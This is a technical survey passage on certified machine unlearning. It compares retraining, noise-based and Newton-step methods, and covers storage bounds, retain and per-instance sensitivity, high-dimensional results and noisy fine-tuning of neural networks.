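They find that a class can be easy to learn and still need a lot of storage for deletion. The VC dimension, the usual measure of how much data learning requires, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. It can stay constant while the storage for deletion grows in proportion to n. The eluder dimension is a better guide to storage. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of points in which the earlier labels never determine the next one. If the developer keeps all the side information in one place, the storage must be at least on the order of the smaller of the eluder dimension and n.

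Limiting the number of deletions to k reduces the storage needed. For rules that divide d-dimensional space with a flat boundary, it is on the order of d^(k−1) to d^k bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. To cover one deletion when no boundary fits the data, the developer finds a group of at most d + 2 points that conflict, meaning no boundary fits them either. Any single deletion that resolves the conflict must come from this group, so the developer only has to store the members whose removal would let a boundary fit the remaining data. The method repeats this search for each further deletion. With d = 50, each extra deletion covered multiplies the storage by about 50, until keeping the dataset would take less space.

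Another option is to give each person a small "ticket" of information to hand in with a deletion request. For the cut-off rules, tickets reduce storage from the order of n to the order of log n. Some other classes need nearly as much space as the dataset even with tickets.

These results are consistent with the Hessian's fixed size of d² numbers. Removing one point moves the minimum of a smooth, strongly convex loss only a little, and noise can hide the error in a rough estimate of that move. By contrast, whether any rule fits the data can depend entirely on one point. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also adapt their tools to finding the rule with the lowest training error, so the storage problem extends beyond yes-or-no answers.

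### The error left after a deletion

Regehr and colleagues compare excess risk at a fixed number of deletions for smooth, strongly convex losses. They set δ = 0 and leave out logarithms and the dependence on L, λ, β and M. The last column below uses n = 100,000, m = 100, d = 100 and ε = 1.

| Method | Rate of excess risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DP training | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 0.01001 |
| Retraining | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.000011 |
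| Warm start: optimise from the trained model, then add noise | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.000011 |
| Newton step | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.00001101 |
| Best possible | 1/n + (m/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.00001098 |

The 1/n term is ordinary sampling error, which exists without any deletions. The (m/n)² term is the error added by losing the most useful m points, as in the coin example. It exceeds the sampling error only when m is above √n, which is about 316 here.

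DP training has about 900 times the error of retraining in this example. Allowing δ = 0.00001 would reduce this to roughly 100 times, judging by Huang and Canonne's deletion capacity for strongly convex losses. With δ = 0, passive noise adds less error than sampling does for up to three deletions. The Newton step's noise adds less error than the unavoidable loss of data does for up to εn/d = 1,000 deletions.

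The Newton step's error bound is close to retraining's only when the constants are left out. With L = M = β = 1 and λ = 0.1, Regehr and colleagues' full bounds are about 0.0011 for retraining and 0.011 for the Newton step, because the squared Newton residual has λ⁶ in its denominator. The rates show how error changes with n, m, d and ε, but a developer choosing a method for a particular model also has to account for λ.

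The Newton rate improves on the one Sekhari and colleagues proved for the same algorithm. They bounded the increase in loss by L times the distance the parameters move, which gives a term of order m/n. But a smooth loss is flat at its minimum, so moving the parameters a small distance from there raises the loss only in proportion to the square of that distance. Regehr and colleagues therefore replace m/n with (m/n)² and square the noise term as well. In the example, this lowers the proven error bound from about 0.0011 to 0.000011.

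The warm-start rate corrects a claim by Allouah and colleagues that deletion capacity is of order n√α regardless of the number of parameters, d, whereas the Newton guarantee falls with d^(1/4). Regehr and colleagues found that the proof of this claim treated the slope of the expected loss as zero at the minimum of the training loss, but the two losses have different minima. For example, if 55 of 100 fair coin flips come up heads, a prediction of 0.55 minimizes squared error on those flips, but the expected squared error on new flips has a slope of 0.1 there.

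Their corrected proof compares the parameters directly and gives the retraining rate plus terms for the optimiser's error and the noise. If those terms are small enough, solving the rate for m still gives a capacity of order n√α, but the constant now depends on the condition number κ. The main claim therefore still holds for strongly convex losses. Allouah and colleagues have since corrected their own analysis too.

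### Why unlearning rarely beats retraining on accuracy

The limit in the last row of the table applies to every (ε, δ)-unlearning algorithm with δ up to 1/5, including those that store the whole dataset. Regehr and colleagues prove it using datasets in which most points are zero and a small fraction, m/(5n), equal some other point v. The mean of the underlying distribution is then a short distance from zero in the direction of v.

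A request for m deletions can almost always remove every non-zero point. The retain set then contains only zeros, regardless of v, so the reference run is the same for every v. The certificate requires the output for each v to be hard to distinguish from that run, but accuracy requires the outputs for different v to be near different means.

The unlearner can partly satisfy both requirements if the reference run occasionally lands near each of those means. An outcome that is likely after a deletion must have a probability of at least roughly e^(−ε) in the reference run. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the reference run can cover only about e^ε distinguishable means. In d dimensions, halving the error makes about 2^d times as many means distinguishable, so ε has to rise by about 0.7d, or about 70 with 100 parameters.

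At ε = 1 and d = 100, the factor e^(−2ε/(d+2)) is 0.98, so the possible gain over retraining is negligible. The factor falls to 0.82 at ε = 10 and 0.14 at ε = 100, but at ε = 100 the certificate allows probability ratios of about 10⁴³, too large for a meaningful guarantee. For any meaningful certificate on a model with more than a few parameters, retraining already has the best achievable rate. Active methods are more accurate than passive noise and can save computation, and the Newton step can also save storage, but they can't improve on retraining's rate.

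This result applies to the worst case. The proven limit and the best algorithm still differ by a factor of κ, except in mean estimation, where they match. Allowing δ > 0 doesn't improve the optimal rate, although it greatly reduces the noise in DP training.

### An algorithm for very weak certificates

When ε is much larger than d, an unlearner can be more accurate than retraining, because "accurate" here means accurate on new data from the original source. The deleted points came from that source too, so a model that still reflects them predicts better. Regehr and colleagues' algorithm exploits this as follows:

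1. Compute the full-data model w_S and the retrained model w_R to high precision, and let r be a bound on the distance between the computed models.
2. With probability 1 − η, return a random point from a small ball around w_S.
3. Otherwise, return a random point from a large ball around w_R, wide enough to contain the small ball around any full-data model that m deletions could have turned into w_R.

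In the reference run, the small ball is centred on w_R and the large ball stays where it is. A result near w_S is possible but unlikely in the reference run, and the algorithm sets η so that the ratio of probabilities is exactly e^ε. The radius of the small ball is the smaller of r and 2r·e^(−ε/(d+2)).

With two parameters and ε = 10, η is about 0.002. After a deletion request, this unlearner returns something close to the old model about 99.8% of the time, with a valid certificate and δ = 0. It moves away from the retrained model, so it is not an active method in the usual sense. It also has to compute the retrained model, so it saves no computation. The algorithm shows what is theoretically possible and, perhaps more usefully, how little forgetting a certificate with a large ε requires.

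The result also depends on how accuracy is defined. Sekhari and colleagues' deletion capacity counts only the error after a real deletion request. Regehr and colleagues also require the reference run to be accurate, and their second algorithm shows what an algorithm can do without this condition. If the dataset is smaller than n and there is nothing to delete, it returns a random point from the large ball, with no preference for the retrained model. This deliberately makes the reference run less accurate, which makes it easier for the output after a real request to stay close to the full-data model.

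This algorithm is optimal under the weaker definition, where the exponent has d in place of d + 2. Regehr and colleagues consider the algorithm contrary to the spirit of unlearning and recommend the stronger definition. The gain is tiny except in the smallest models. The objection still matters for any comparison of methods, because a method could score well by making its own benchmark worse.

### Requirements of each method

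As before, c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, γ = (β − λ)/(β + λ) and I is the number of gradient steps. Operation counts leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions | Noise per parameter | Computation at deletion | Storage besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | ε = δ = 0 | None | None | Full training run | Retained data |
| Passive: output perturbation | (ε, δ) | L, λ > 0 | c·mL/(nλ) | None, or d random draws | None |
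| Active: one Newton step | (ε, δ) | L, M, λ > 0 | c·m²L²M/(2n²λ³) | md² + d³ | Hessian, d² numbers |
| Active: I gradient steps | (ε, δ) | L, β, λ > 0 | γ^I · c·mL/(nλ) | I·nd | Retained data |
| Regehr and colleagues' algorithm | ε, with δ = 0 | L, β, λ > 0 | A random point from one of two balls | κ·nd | Whole dataset |

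## Setting the noise from the actual data instead of the worst case

The noise formulas so far use constants that must hold for every possible dataset, so a developer with well-behaved data adds as much noise as one with badly behaved data. Heinzler and colleagues prove that, in unlearning, the developer can instead measure how much the model could change around the actual retain set, set the noise from that, and keep the same (ε, δ) certificate.

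Their measure, retain sensitivity, is easiest to understand in comparison with two older ones. In each case, f is a function that turns a dataset into a model.

| Measure | Largest change in f |
|---|---|
| Global sensitivity | Between any two datasets that differ in at most m points |
| Local sensitivity at S | Between S and any dataset that differs from S in at most m points |
| Retain sensitivity at R | Between R and R with any m or fewer points added |

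Retain sensitivity is RS(R) = max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖, where Z ranges over all sets of at most m points. It is at most the local sensitivity at R, which is at most the global sensitivity. For a passive method, f is ordinary training. For an active method, f also includes the update, so RS(R) bounds the residual.

### Why the noise may depend on the retain set

Let the noise's standard deviation be σ(R) = c·RS(R), with the same multiplier c as before. The developer ends up with R both in the actual history, after removing U, and in the reference run, which starts with R. Since σ(R) depends only on R, it is the same in both cases, and the two outputs follow Gaussian distributions of equal width. Their centres are at most RS(R) apart, because U is one of the sets Z in the maximum that defines RS(R). The Gaussian formula then gives the (ε, δ) bound.

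This argument works for every R and every U, so the result is the full standard guarantee. Gaussian noise that has to cover every possible forget set can't be much smaller, because some Z comes close to the maximum. The unlearner needs the retained data, or at least enough information to compute σ(R), so the result doesn't conflict with Huang and Canonne's limit on unlearners without side information. Regehr and colleagues independently use the same freedom to let the algorithm depend on R. In their two-ball algorithm, the position of the large ball depends only on R.

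The argument fails for differential privacy because each of the two datasets being compared would set its own noise level. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) uses the median to illustrate how the amount of noise can then reveal information about the data.

The median of seven 0s and five 100s is 0, and it stays 0 if any one number is added or removed. The local sensitivity is therefore zero, and the developer publishes exactly 0. With one fewer 0 in the dataset, the median is still 0, but adding a 100 would move it to 50, so the developer has to add a lot of noise and will almost never publish exactly 0. Anyone who sees an exact 0 can therefore tell which dataset it came from. Nissim and colleagues solve this by using an upper bound on local sensitivity that changes only slightly between neighbouring datasets, which usually means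 adding more noise.

### Why the noise may not depend on the deleted points

The noise is set to cover every possible Z, even though the developer knows which points to delete, because the reference run never contained U and so can't reproduce a noise level based on it.

Suppose 1,000 people earn between 20,000 and 40,000 a year and one more person earns a billion. Deleting the billionaire moves the mean income by about a million. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, noise scaled to this deletion has a standard deviation of about 9.7 million. In the reference run, without the billionaire, removing any one person moves the mean by at most about 20, so the noise has a standard deviation of only about 194. Anyone who saw a published mean of minus six million could infer that the billionaire had been in the data, because the reference run would almost never produce that value.

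Retain sensitivity avoids this by covering every point that someone could have added. For a mean, it reduces the noise by at most about half, because an extreme new value moves the mean by a similar amount whatever the other values are. The reduction is much larger for other statistics.

### Medians, principal components and margins

If all values lie between 0 and 100, the global sensitivity of the median is 50 for one point and 100 for two or more. The worst dataset has half its values at each end, so two extra points can move the median from one end to the other. But m extra points can move the median past at most m/2 of the retained values, rounded up, so retain sensitivity depends only on the spacing of the retained values near the median.

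With 10,001 retained values spaced 0.01 apart, ten extra points move the median by at most five places, or 0.05, so the noise falls from about 970 to 0.48. If the retained values cluster at the two ends instead, retain sensitivity is large because a few extra points can move the median from one end to the other.

Outliers can also inflate global sensitivity. Heinzler and colleagues tested this on the minimum spanning tree of a network, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. The worst-case bound is proportional to the largest possible link weight. In a network of migration within Austria, where the median weight is 2 and the largest is 28,010, retain sensitivity was orders of magnitude smaller than global sensitivity. In a Bitcoin trust network, where most weights are between 12 and 16 and the largest is 21, the two sensitivities were close.

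Principal component analysis finds the k directions in which the data vary most. If the k-th and (k+1)-th directions have almost equal variance, a single point can swap them, so the global sensitivity is large. On the retain set, the developer can measure the gap between the two variances. For data vectors no longer than B, the retain sensitivity is at most

4√2·mB² / ((n + m)·gap),

where the output is the matrix that projects data onto the chosen directions, and n counts the retained points. With a million points, ten deletions, B = 1 and a gap of 0.1, this is about 0.0006. A full swap of two directions is a change of about 1.4.

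A maximum-margin classifier, or hard-margin support vector machine, separates two classes by the widest possible empty strip. The margin is half the strip's width, and the weight vector has length 1/margin. Extra points can only narrow the strip. Suppose the margin is a_R on the retain set and at least a on any data the classifier could encounter. The retain sensitivity is then at most √(1/a² − 1/a_R²), however many points people delete, while the global sensitivity is 1/a. If a_R is 5% larger than a, using the retain sensitivity instead of the global one reduces the noise by about 70%.

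But nobody knows a. Heinzler and colleagues used the full dataset's margin instead in their experiments and suggest domain knowledge as another source. A margin measured on the full dataset depends on the deleted points, so using it in practice would bring back the billionaire problem.

### Curvature measured on the retain set

For regression and other forms of risk minimisation, the worst-case formulas rely on λ, the curvature guaranteed for every dataset, which usually comes only from the penalty. Retain sensitivity replaces λ with λ_R, the smallest curvature of the retained loss F_R over all directions and all parameters the developer allows.

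The argument behind the stability bound also works with F_R in place of F_S, so w_S is at most mL/(nλ_R) from w_R. Passive noise therefore shrinks by the factor λ/λ_R.

Data contribute curvature when they vary in every direction. For linear regression, λ_R is λ plus the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, where X is the table of retained data vectors. This eigenvalue is the mean squared size of the data in the direction where they are smallest. For logistic regression, the data add less than the full eigenvalue, because the loss flattens once predictions become confident. If data vectors and parameters both have length at most 1, the data add at least about a fifth of the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue gives a finite bound even with no penalty, when the worst-case bound is infinite.

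The Newton step gains the most. Its residual bound has λ³ in the denominator, so its noise shrinks by (λ/λ_R)³.

This changes the comparison between passive noise and a Newton step when λ is small. In the earlier example with 10,000 points and ten deletions, the Newton certificate at λ = 0.01 needed noise of 4.8, five times the passive noise of 0.97. If the retain set has a curvature of 0.1, the Newton step needs noise of 0.0048 and the passive method needs 0.097. The crossover is still at about 0.022, but λ_R now has to exceed it instead of λ. A small penalty no longer rules out the Newton step, although data that barely vary in some direction still do. The developer can also keep the penalty that gives the best predictions instead of raising it in anticipation of deletions.

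The model also needs fewer gradient steps, because it starts closer to w_R and each step removes a larger share of the remaining distance. In the earlier example with 100,000 points and λ = 0.0001, cutting the noise from 9.7 to 0.0097 took about 8,640 steps. With λ_R = 0.005, reaching the same noise level takes about 75 steps.

Retain sensitivity can also strengthen an existing certificate. Suppose a developer has released a model with Gaussian output noise that gives DP at ε = 0.5 for one record. If the retain sensitivity is 2% of the global sensitivity, the same model satisfies unlearning for ten deletions at ε = 0.1, without more noise or a second release.

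### Tests on handwritten digits

Heinzler and colleagues tested these ideas on 10,000 MNIST images, with a classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They certified one deletion at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. The smallest eigenvalue for the original images is close to zero, so using the actual data instead of the worst case gains almost nothing. They therefore replaced the pixels of each image with 15, 20, 25 or 50 random combinations of them.

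The table shows the bounds computed from the reported eigenvalues for logistic regression with λ = 0.0001, L = 1, M = ¼ and parameter vectors of norm at most 1.

| Source of the curvature | Smallest eigenvalue | λ_R | Passive noise | Newton noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only (worst case) | – | 0.0001 | 6.5 | 8,100 |
| 15 dimensions | 0.0251 | 0.0050 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 20 dimensions | 0.0173 | 0.0035 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
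| 25 dimensions | 0.0126 | 0.0026 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 50 dimensions | 0.0002 | 0.00014 | 4.6 | 3,000 |

With 15 to 25 dimensions, measuring the curvature cuts the Newton noise by a factor of more than 10,000. The Newton noise ends up close to the passive noise, so most of this reduction only makes up for the loose worst-case Newton bound. With 50 dimensions, the retain set hardly helps either method.

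When Heinzler and colleagues set the noise from the retain set, Descent-to-Delete and the Newton step were often nearly as accurate as retraining for small values of the penalty λ. With worst-case noise, the same methods often did little better than guessing at those values. Worst-case noise also gave usable models when λ was large, but retraining was often most accurate when λ was small. The comparison is with retraining on the projected data, so it leaves out any accuracy lost through the projection.

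The 50-dimensional model with squared-error loss and a small penalty was still too noisy to be useful after 1,000 gradient steps. At λ = 0.00001, its λ_R is about 0.0002. If the steepest curvature is near 1, 1,000 steps shorten the distance to the retrained model by only about a third. The noise on each parameter would fall from roughly 3 to 2, but the model's whole parameter vector has length at most 1.

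### Noise for one particular deletion

Noise set by retain sensitivity still has to cover the most damaging points anyone could have added, although most deletion requests concern ordinary ones. Benarroch and colleagues instead set the noise based on the point requested for deletion. The standard definition does not allow this, so they use a weaker certificate, per-instance unlearning, which covers only one request on one dataset. Its reference run has an empty deletion request but uses the same noise level as the actual run. The two runs therefore differ only in the model, and the guarantee does not cover the noise level itself.

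In the simplest version, training is noiseless gradient descent from a fixed starting point. The developer records how strongly each data point pulls on the model along the way:

1. At training step k, compute Δ_{i,k} = η‖∇f(w_k, z_i)‖, the distance that point i moves the parameters in that step.
2. Update a running total for the point, N_i ← γN_i + Δ_{i,k}. The factor γ accounts for later steps shrinking the effect of earlier ones.
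3. When someone asks to delete point i, take K noisy gradient steps on the retained data.

At the end of training, N_i bounds the distance between the trained model and the one that the same training would have produced without point i. The noise added at each unlearning step has standard deviation

s_i = γ^K·N_i / (μ·√(1 + γ² + … + γ^(2(K−1)))).

Here μ is the largest separation, in standard deviations, that ε and δ allow between two bell curves. The formula is the earlier one for adding noise at every step, with the measured N_i replacing the worst-case distance. The developer stores one number per training point, and adding these numbers for a group of points gives a valid but looser bound for the group.

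Benarroch and colleagues checked the bound N_i on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, by retraining without each of eight points, one at a time. The true distance varied by a factor of about 2,000 between points, but N_i was only 1.3 to 2.6 times the true distance.

If training is noisy, the pulls are random, so the developer can't treat the recorded values as fixed. Benarroch and colleagues solve this only for ridge regression, where the model's error on each point has a known normal distribution at every step. They compute a limit that the pulls rarely exceed and include the small probability of exceeding it in δ.

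### How much the noise varies between points

The main test used NYU-Depth, a set of indoor photos with measured distances. DINOv2, an existing image model used unchanged, turned 150 photos into 38,400 patches with 1,536 features each. A ridge regression then predicted the depth of each patch. Training took 800 steps and unlearning took 80.

Among five representative points, the noise needed at ε = 0.1 ranged from 3.8 to 38.2. These points came from the 93% of patches with the smallest average gradients, so the full spread is wider. The median point needs 14.8, while a single level that covers every training point would be 161.5. At ε = 1, the typical prediction error after a deletion was 0.61 metres with per-instance noise and 3.0 metres with the single level.

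The gap was larger on CIFAR-10. The classifier was 98.1% accurate before any deletion. At ε = 0.1, its average accuracy after a deletion was 95.2% with per-instance noise and 41.8% with a single shared noise level. The gradient of this classifier's loss almost vanishes once the model fits a point well, so the median point needed 161 times less noise than the shared level. The 173 training images that the model misclassified gained little because they still needed at least 45% of the shared noise.

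On NYU-Depth, Benarroch and colleagues also compared their method with Langevin unlearning and DP training, both of which capped each point's gradient at a fixed size.

| Method at ε = 0.1 | Prediction error (metres) |
|---|---|
| Per-instance noise, four easiest of the five points | 0.8 to 3.0 |
| Per-instance noise, hardest of the five points | 5.8 |
| Their method with one cap for all points | 4.5 |
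| Langevin unlearning | 5.4 |
| DP training | 3.7 to 3.9 |

Per-instance noise does best for typical points but worst for the hardest one, since nothing limits how much that point can change the model during training. DP training also protects every record from the start. Much of the advantage of per-instance noise over Langevin unlearning comes from treating points individually. With one cap for all points, the two methods perform about equally from ε = 0.5 upward.

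The comparison with the Newton step depends on how long the model is trained. For ridge regression, a Newton step is exact at the minimum, but after 1,000 training steps the model was still so far from the minimum that Guo and colleagues' certificate gave an ε of about 4,000. At the same noise setting of 0.5, the per-instance method gave values between about 1 and 10 after a single unlearning step. The Newton certificate became competitive after about 5,000 training steps.

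This result favours per-instance noise only when the model isn't trained to the minimum, which would have been easy to reach in this test. The per-instance method already uses a matrix decomposition that took 1.4 seconds on a laptop, compared with 3.7 seconds for the 800 training steps. The same decomposition gives the exact ridge solution, from which a Newton step can delete a point without any noise. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a more convincing case for per-instance noise because it has no such exact solution.

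### What the noise level reveals

Someone who knows the retained data could retrain the model, compare it with the released one and estimate the noise level from how much the parameters differ. Benarroch and colleagues therefore assume that observers learn the noise level. The noise level increases with N_i, so a high level suggests that the deleted record was unusual or that the model fitted it badly. This could help an observer work out which of two people asked for deletion, a comparison that the per-instance certificate does not directly cover.

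Randomising the noise level does not solve the problem. If the level must look nearly the same for every possible request and must never be too low for any of them, almost every request has to receive the worst-case amount, which would cancel the gain from using the actual data.

The developer can limit the leak by rounding the noise up to one of a few levels chosen in advance. On NYU-Depth, seven levels, each twice the one before, cover all the training points. The choice of level reveals less than three bits about the request, and no request gets more than twice the noise it needs. If two possible deletions leave the same retain set and share a level, they are (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-indistinguishable to an observer who knows that retain set.

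### The cost of measuring the retain set

Setting per-instance noise takes little computation, because the developer collects the totals during training or, for ridge regression, computes the limits in seconds. Computing retain sensitivity can take far more. To find the values around the median of the retain set, the developer has to find that median. The gap between principal components requires a principal component analysis of the retain set, and the margin requires training the classifier on it. In all three cases, the developer has to retrain the model to find the noise level, and could then release the retrained model without noise.

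Curvature is more promising. For linear regression, the developer can store XᵀX, subtract the deleted points' share and find the smallest eigenvalue in about d³ operations, roughly as many as a Newton step takes. Logistic regression also needs a limit on the length of the parameters. Heinzler and colleagues kept the parameters within length 1 in their gradient-descent tests. For the Newton tests, they instead calculated a limit from the retrained model, because the Newton derivation needs a true minimum with zero gradient, and constraining the parameters can prevent the model from reaching one. Those tests show how much accuracy better calibration could preserve, but a developer following the same procedure would save no computation. Heinzler and colleagues leave efficient estimates of retain sensitivity to future work.

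Retain sensitivity also doesn't protect the people who stay in the dataset. The noise level depends on their records, so it can reveal something about them, as the exact 0 did in the median example. Deletion can expose them even without this noise. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks, even under perfect retraining, an attacker with a few records of their own can use deletion requests to reconstruct almost the entire dataset.

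## High-dimensional models and neural networks

Data add curvature to the loss only in directions where they vary. A model with about as many parameters (d) as training points (n) has many directions in which the data hardly vary. Theorists study such models by letting n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. In this regime, the worst-case bounds on the Newton step become useless, although the step still works.

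*Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies penalised linear models, such as logistic regression, in this setting. It assumes the data vectors are independent Gaussian draws with a length of about 1, and it keeps the penalty on the total loss fixed as n grows. The average loss then has a guaranteed curvature λ of only about 1/n. With the other constants set to 1, the earlier bounds become m for the passive distance and nm²/2 for the Newton residual. For one deletion from 10,000 points, the residual bound is 5,000, although the retrained model is at most 1 away from the original.

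The true residual is far smaller. Deleting a point moves the parameters by about the same distance at any n, but in so many dimensions this movement is almost perpendicular to each retained data vector, so each retained point's prediction changes by only about 1/√n. The Newton step's error comes from the squares of these changes, which are about 1/n each. These n errors point in scattered directions, so they combine to about √n · (1/n) = 1/√n. Zou and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the residual is at most of order √(m³/n) after one step and m³/n after two.

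In simulations with 904 to 5,705 parameters, the one-step residual shrank like 1/√n, as the theory predicts, and the two-step residual shrank like 1/n^1.5, faster than the proven rate. The residuals also grew more slowly with the number of deletions m than the bounds allow, roughly as m after one step and m² after two. This held even for a set of 25,000 film reviews with 12,610 word-count features, which are far from Gaussian.

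### One Newton step or two

Zou and colleagues conclude that one Newton step is not enough in this setting, even for a single deletion. The reason is their certificate, which sets δ = 0 but may fail on unusual datasets, whose total probability shrinks to zero as n grows. To hide a residual r, they add the exponential noise used in pure DP, which here has an average length of dr/ε.

Accuracy here means how closely the loss on a new data point matches the retrained model's loss. Excess risk would not work as a measure, because even the retrained model's excess risk does not vanish when d grows with n. A linear model predicts from the score xᵀw. If x has length 1 and a random direction, the noise changes the score by about √d·r/ε, which is 1/√d of the noise's length. After one step r is about 1/√n, so √d·r stays constant as n and d grow together, and the change in score does not shrink with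 more data. After two steps r is about 1/n, and the change shrinks like 1/√n.

Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, use the same bound on the one-step residual but reach the opposite conclusion. Their certificate requires that, for an observer, telling unlearned models from reference models is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of equal width whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. This means that at every rate of false alarms on reference models, the observer must miss unlearned models at least as often as the best test for the two curves would miss at the same rate.

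At μ = 0.75, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect at most 18.5% of unlearned models. Gaussian noise with standard deviation r/μ per parameter is exactly enough to guarantee this limit. The noise vector's length is about √d·r/μ instead of dr/ε, so it changes a new point's score by about r/μ. After a single Newton step, this change shrinks like 1/√n. In Pandey and colleagues' theory, the error still vanishes as long as the number of deletions m grows more slowly than n^(1/4).

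The two papers' results therefore match on the Newton step but differ on the noise. The second result doesn't require the Gaussian certificate, because the ordinary (ε, δ) certificate with a small positive δ also permits Gaussian noise. The table shows the typical change in a new point's score at ε = 0.5, with constants and logarithmic factors in the residual set to 1.

| Method | n = d = 10,000 | n = d = 1,000,000 |
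|---|---|---|
| One step, δ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One step, δ = 0.00001 | 0.097 | 0.0097 |
| Two steps, δ = 0 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

In logistic regression, a change of 2 in the log-odds turns a predicted probability of 50% into 88% or 12%. A developer can stop after one step if a small δ is acceptable, but should take a second if δ must be 0. The second step isn't a large burden, because retraining by Newton's method took between four and 20 steps in Zou and colleagues' tests.

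Zou and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the residual, which doesn't prove that one step fails, but their simulations suggest that the bound can't be improved much. Pandey and colleagues simulated both kinds of noise after one step, with n = d between 500 and 5,000. As d grew, the error stayed flat under the exponential noise and fell roughly like 1/√d under the Gaussian noise. They set both ε and μ to 0.75, but μ = 0.75 is the weaker guarantee, corresponding to an ε of about 3.1 at δ = 0.00001. Matching ε = 0.75 would take about five times as much Gaussian noise, which would narrow the gap without changing the trend.

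More deletions call for more steps under the δ = 0 certificate. Zou and colleagues prove that t steps are enough if

t > 1 + log₂((1 + α)/(1 − 3α)), where α = ln(m + 1)/ln(n).

Applied literally to a million training points, this formula gives two Newton steps for one deletion, three for nine and four for 31. It breaks down at about 100 deletions, when the trained model may be too far from the retrained one for the steps to converge quickly.

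Neither result yet gives a developer a usable noise level. The proven constants can be very large, so Zou and colleagues set the noise in their tests by retraining without each of 100 random forget sets and scaling up the largest residual they found. A developer who has enough compute for this has little need for unlearning, because they can retrain without the deleted data instead.

### Newton steps in neural networks

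The training loss of an ordinary neural network has many minima, so the retrained model depends on the random starting point and the order of the data. The loss's Hessian H can also have zero or negative eigenvalues, in which case the Newton step may not exist or may increase the loss.

The usual repair is to add a positive number a to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + aI. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* that the resulting step is a substitute for the true shift to the retrained model rather than an exact estimate of it. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) combine this repair with a limit C on the length of the parameter vector. Two models within that limit are at most 2C apart, so the proof has a finite starting distance even without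 convexity.

The earlier derivation of the Newton residual carries over with two extra terms. Let D be the distance from the trained model to the retrained one, h the smallest curvature of H, and G the length of the gradient that remains at the retrained model because training stopped early. If a is large enough to make a + h positive, then

‖w̄ − w_R‖ ≤ (½MD² + aD + G)/(a + h).

The term aD appears because the added curvature shortens the step. If h is zero or negative, aD/(a + h) alone is at least D, so the proven residual is never smaller than the distance a passive method would have to hide. The step may bring the network closer to the retrained one, but this bound does not reflect that improvement, and the noise has to be scaled to the bound.

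The developer also has to know h and the other constants. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) object in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that Zhang and colleagues' method needs a smooth loss and the value of the smallest curvature at a unique best model. Common networks with kinked activation functions, such as the rectified linear unit, don't have a smooth loss.

*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, by Qiao and colleagues (2025), avoids storing the Hessian H by keeping one vector for each training point. The vector estimates how far that point has moved the parameters during training. Each time training uses the point, its gradient contributes a small displacement, which every later step multiplies by I − ηH, where η is the step size. A computer can multiply a vector by H without forming H. To delete m points from a model with d parameters, the developer adds their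 vectors to the model, which takes only about md operations, and then adds noise.

This active method deletes data very quickly, but it does most of the work and uses most of the storage during training. With 60,000 training points and a million parameters, the displacement vectors need 480 gigabytes at 8 bytes per number, compared with 8 terabytes for the Hessian. With 20,000 parameters, the vectors need 9.6 gigabytes and the Hessian only 3.2. The developer also has to carry the vectors through every later training step, before anyone has asked for a deletion.

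### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues drop the attempt to predict the retrained network and instead limit how far apart any two runs can be. Their method, noisy fine-tuning, works with any loss and any original training procedure:

1. Shorten the parameter vector to length C₀ if it is longer.
2. Compute a gradient on a batch of retained data and shorten it to length C₁ if it is longer.
3. Take a step of size η along the shortened gradient and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.
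4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T noisy steps, then continue with ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data.

After the first step, the actual run and the reference run start at most 2C₀ apart. The two gradients may point in opposite directions, so each later step can widen the gap by up to 2ηC₁. Over T steps the noise has to hide a total of 2C₀ + 2ηC₁T, in T equal portions. The privacy cost of each portion is proportional to its square divided by σ², so the total cost is proportional to (C₀ + ηC₁T)²/(Tσ²). Koloskova and colleagues show that it is enough to set

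σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T).

Shortening the gradients removes the need for the smoothness and convexity assumptions of earlier proofs. As in the convex case, fine-tuning the model after adding noise can't weaken the certificate.

The formula gives the least noise per step at T = C₀/(ηC₁). At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise from all the steps then adds up to a standard deviation of about 20C₀ per parameter. Adding noise once to the shortened model, as in output perturbation, requires a standard deviation of only 9.7C₀. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter calculation in practice, but any advantage over output perturbation must come from the gradient steps, which can repair the model between small additions of noise.

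A second version clips the model's parameter vector, instead of the gradient, before adding noise at each step. Each step leaves ε unchanged and multiplies δ by a factor below 1, so the number of steps needed grows only with ln(1/δ).

They tested both versions at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 by deleting a random 10% of the training data. For CIFAR-10 they used a small network with 20,000 parameters. The table gives the number of passes over the data needed to reach each accuracy.

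| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise once, then fine-tuning | Shortened gradients | Shortened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving is largest at low accuracies and shrinks as training continues. Output perturbation followed by fine-tuning, a passive method with a repair phase, achieves most of this saving.

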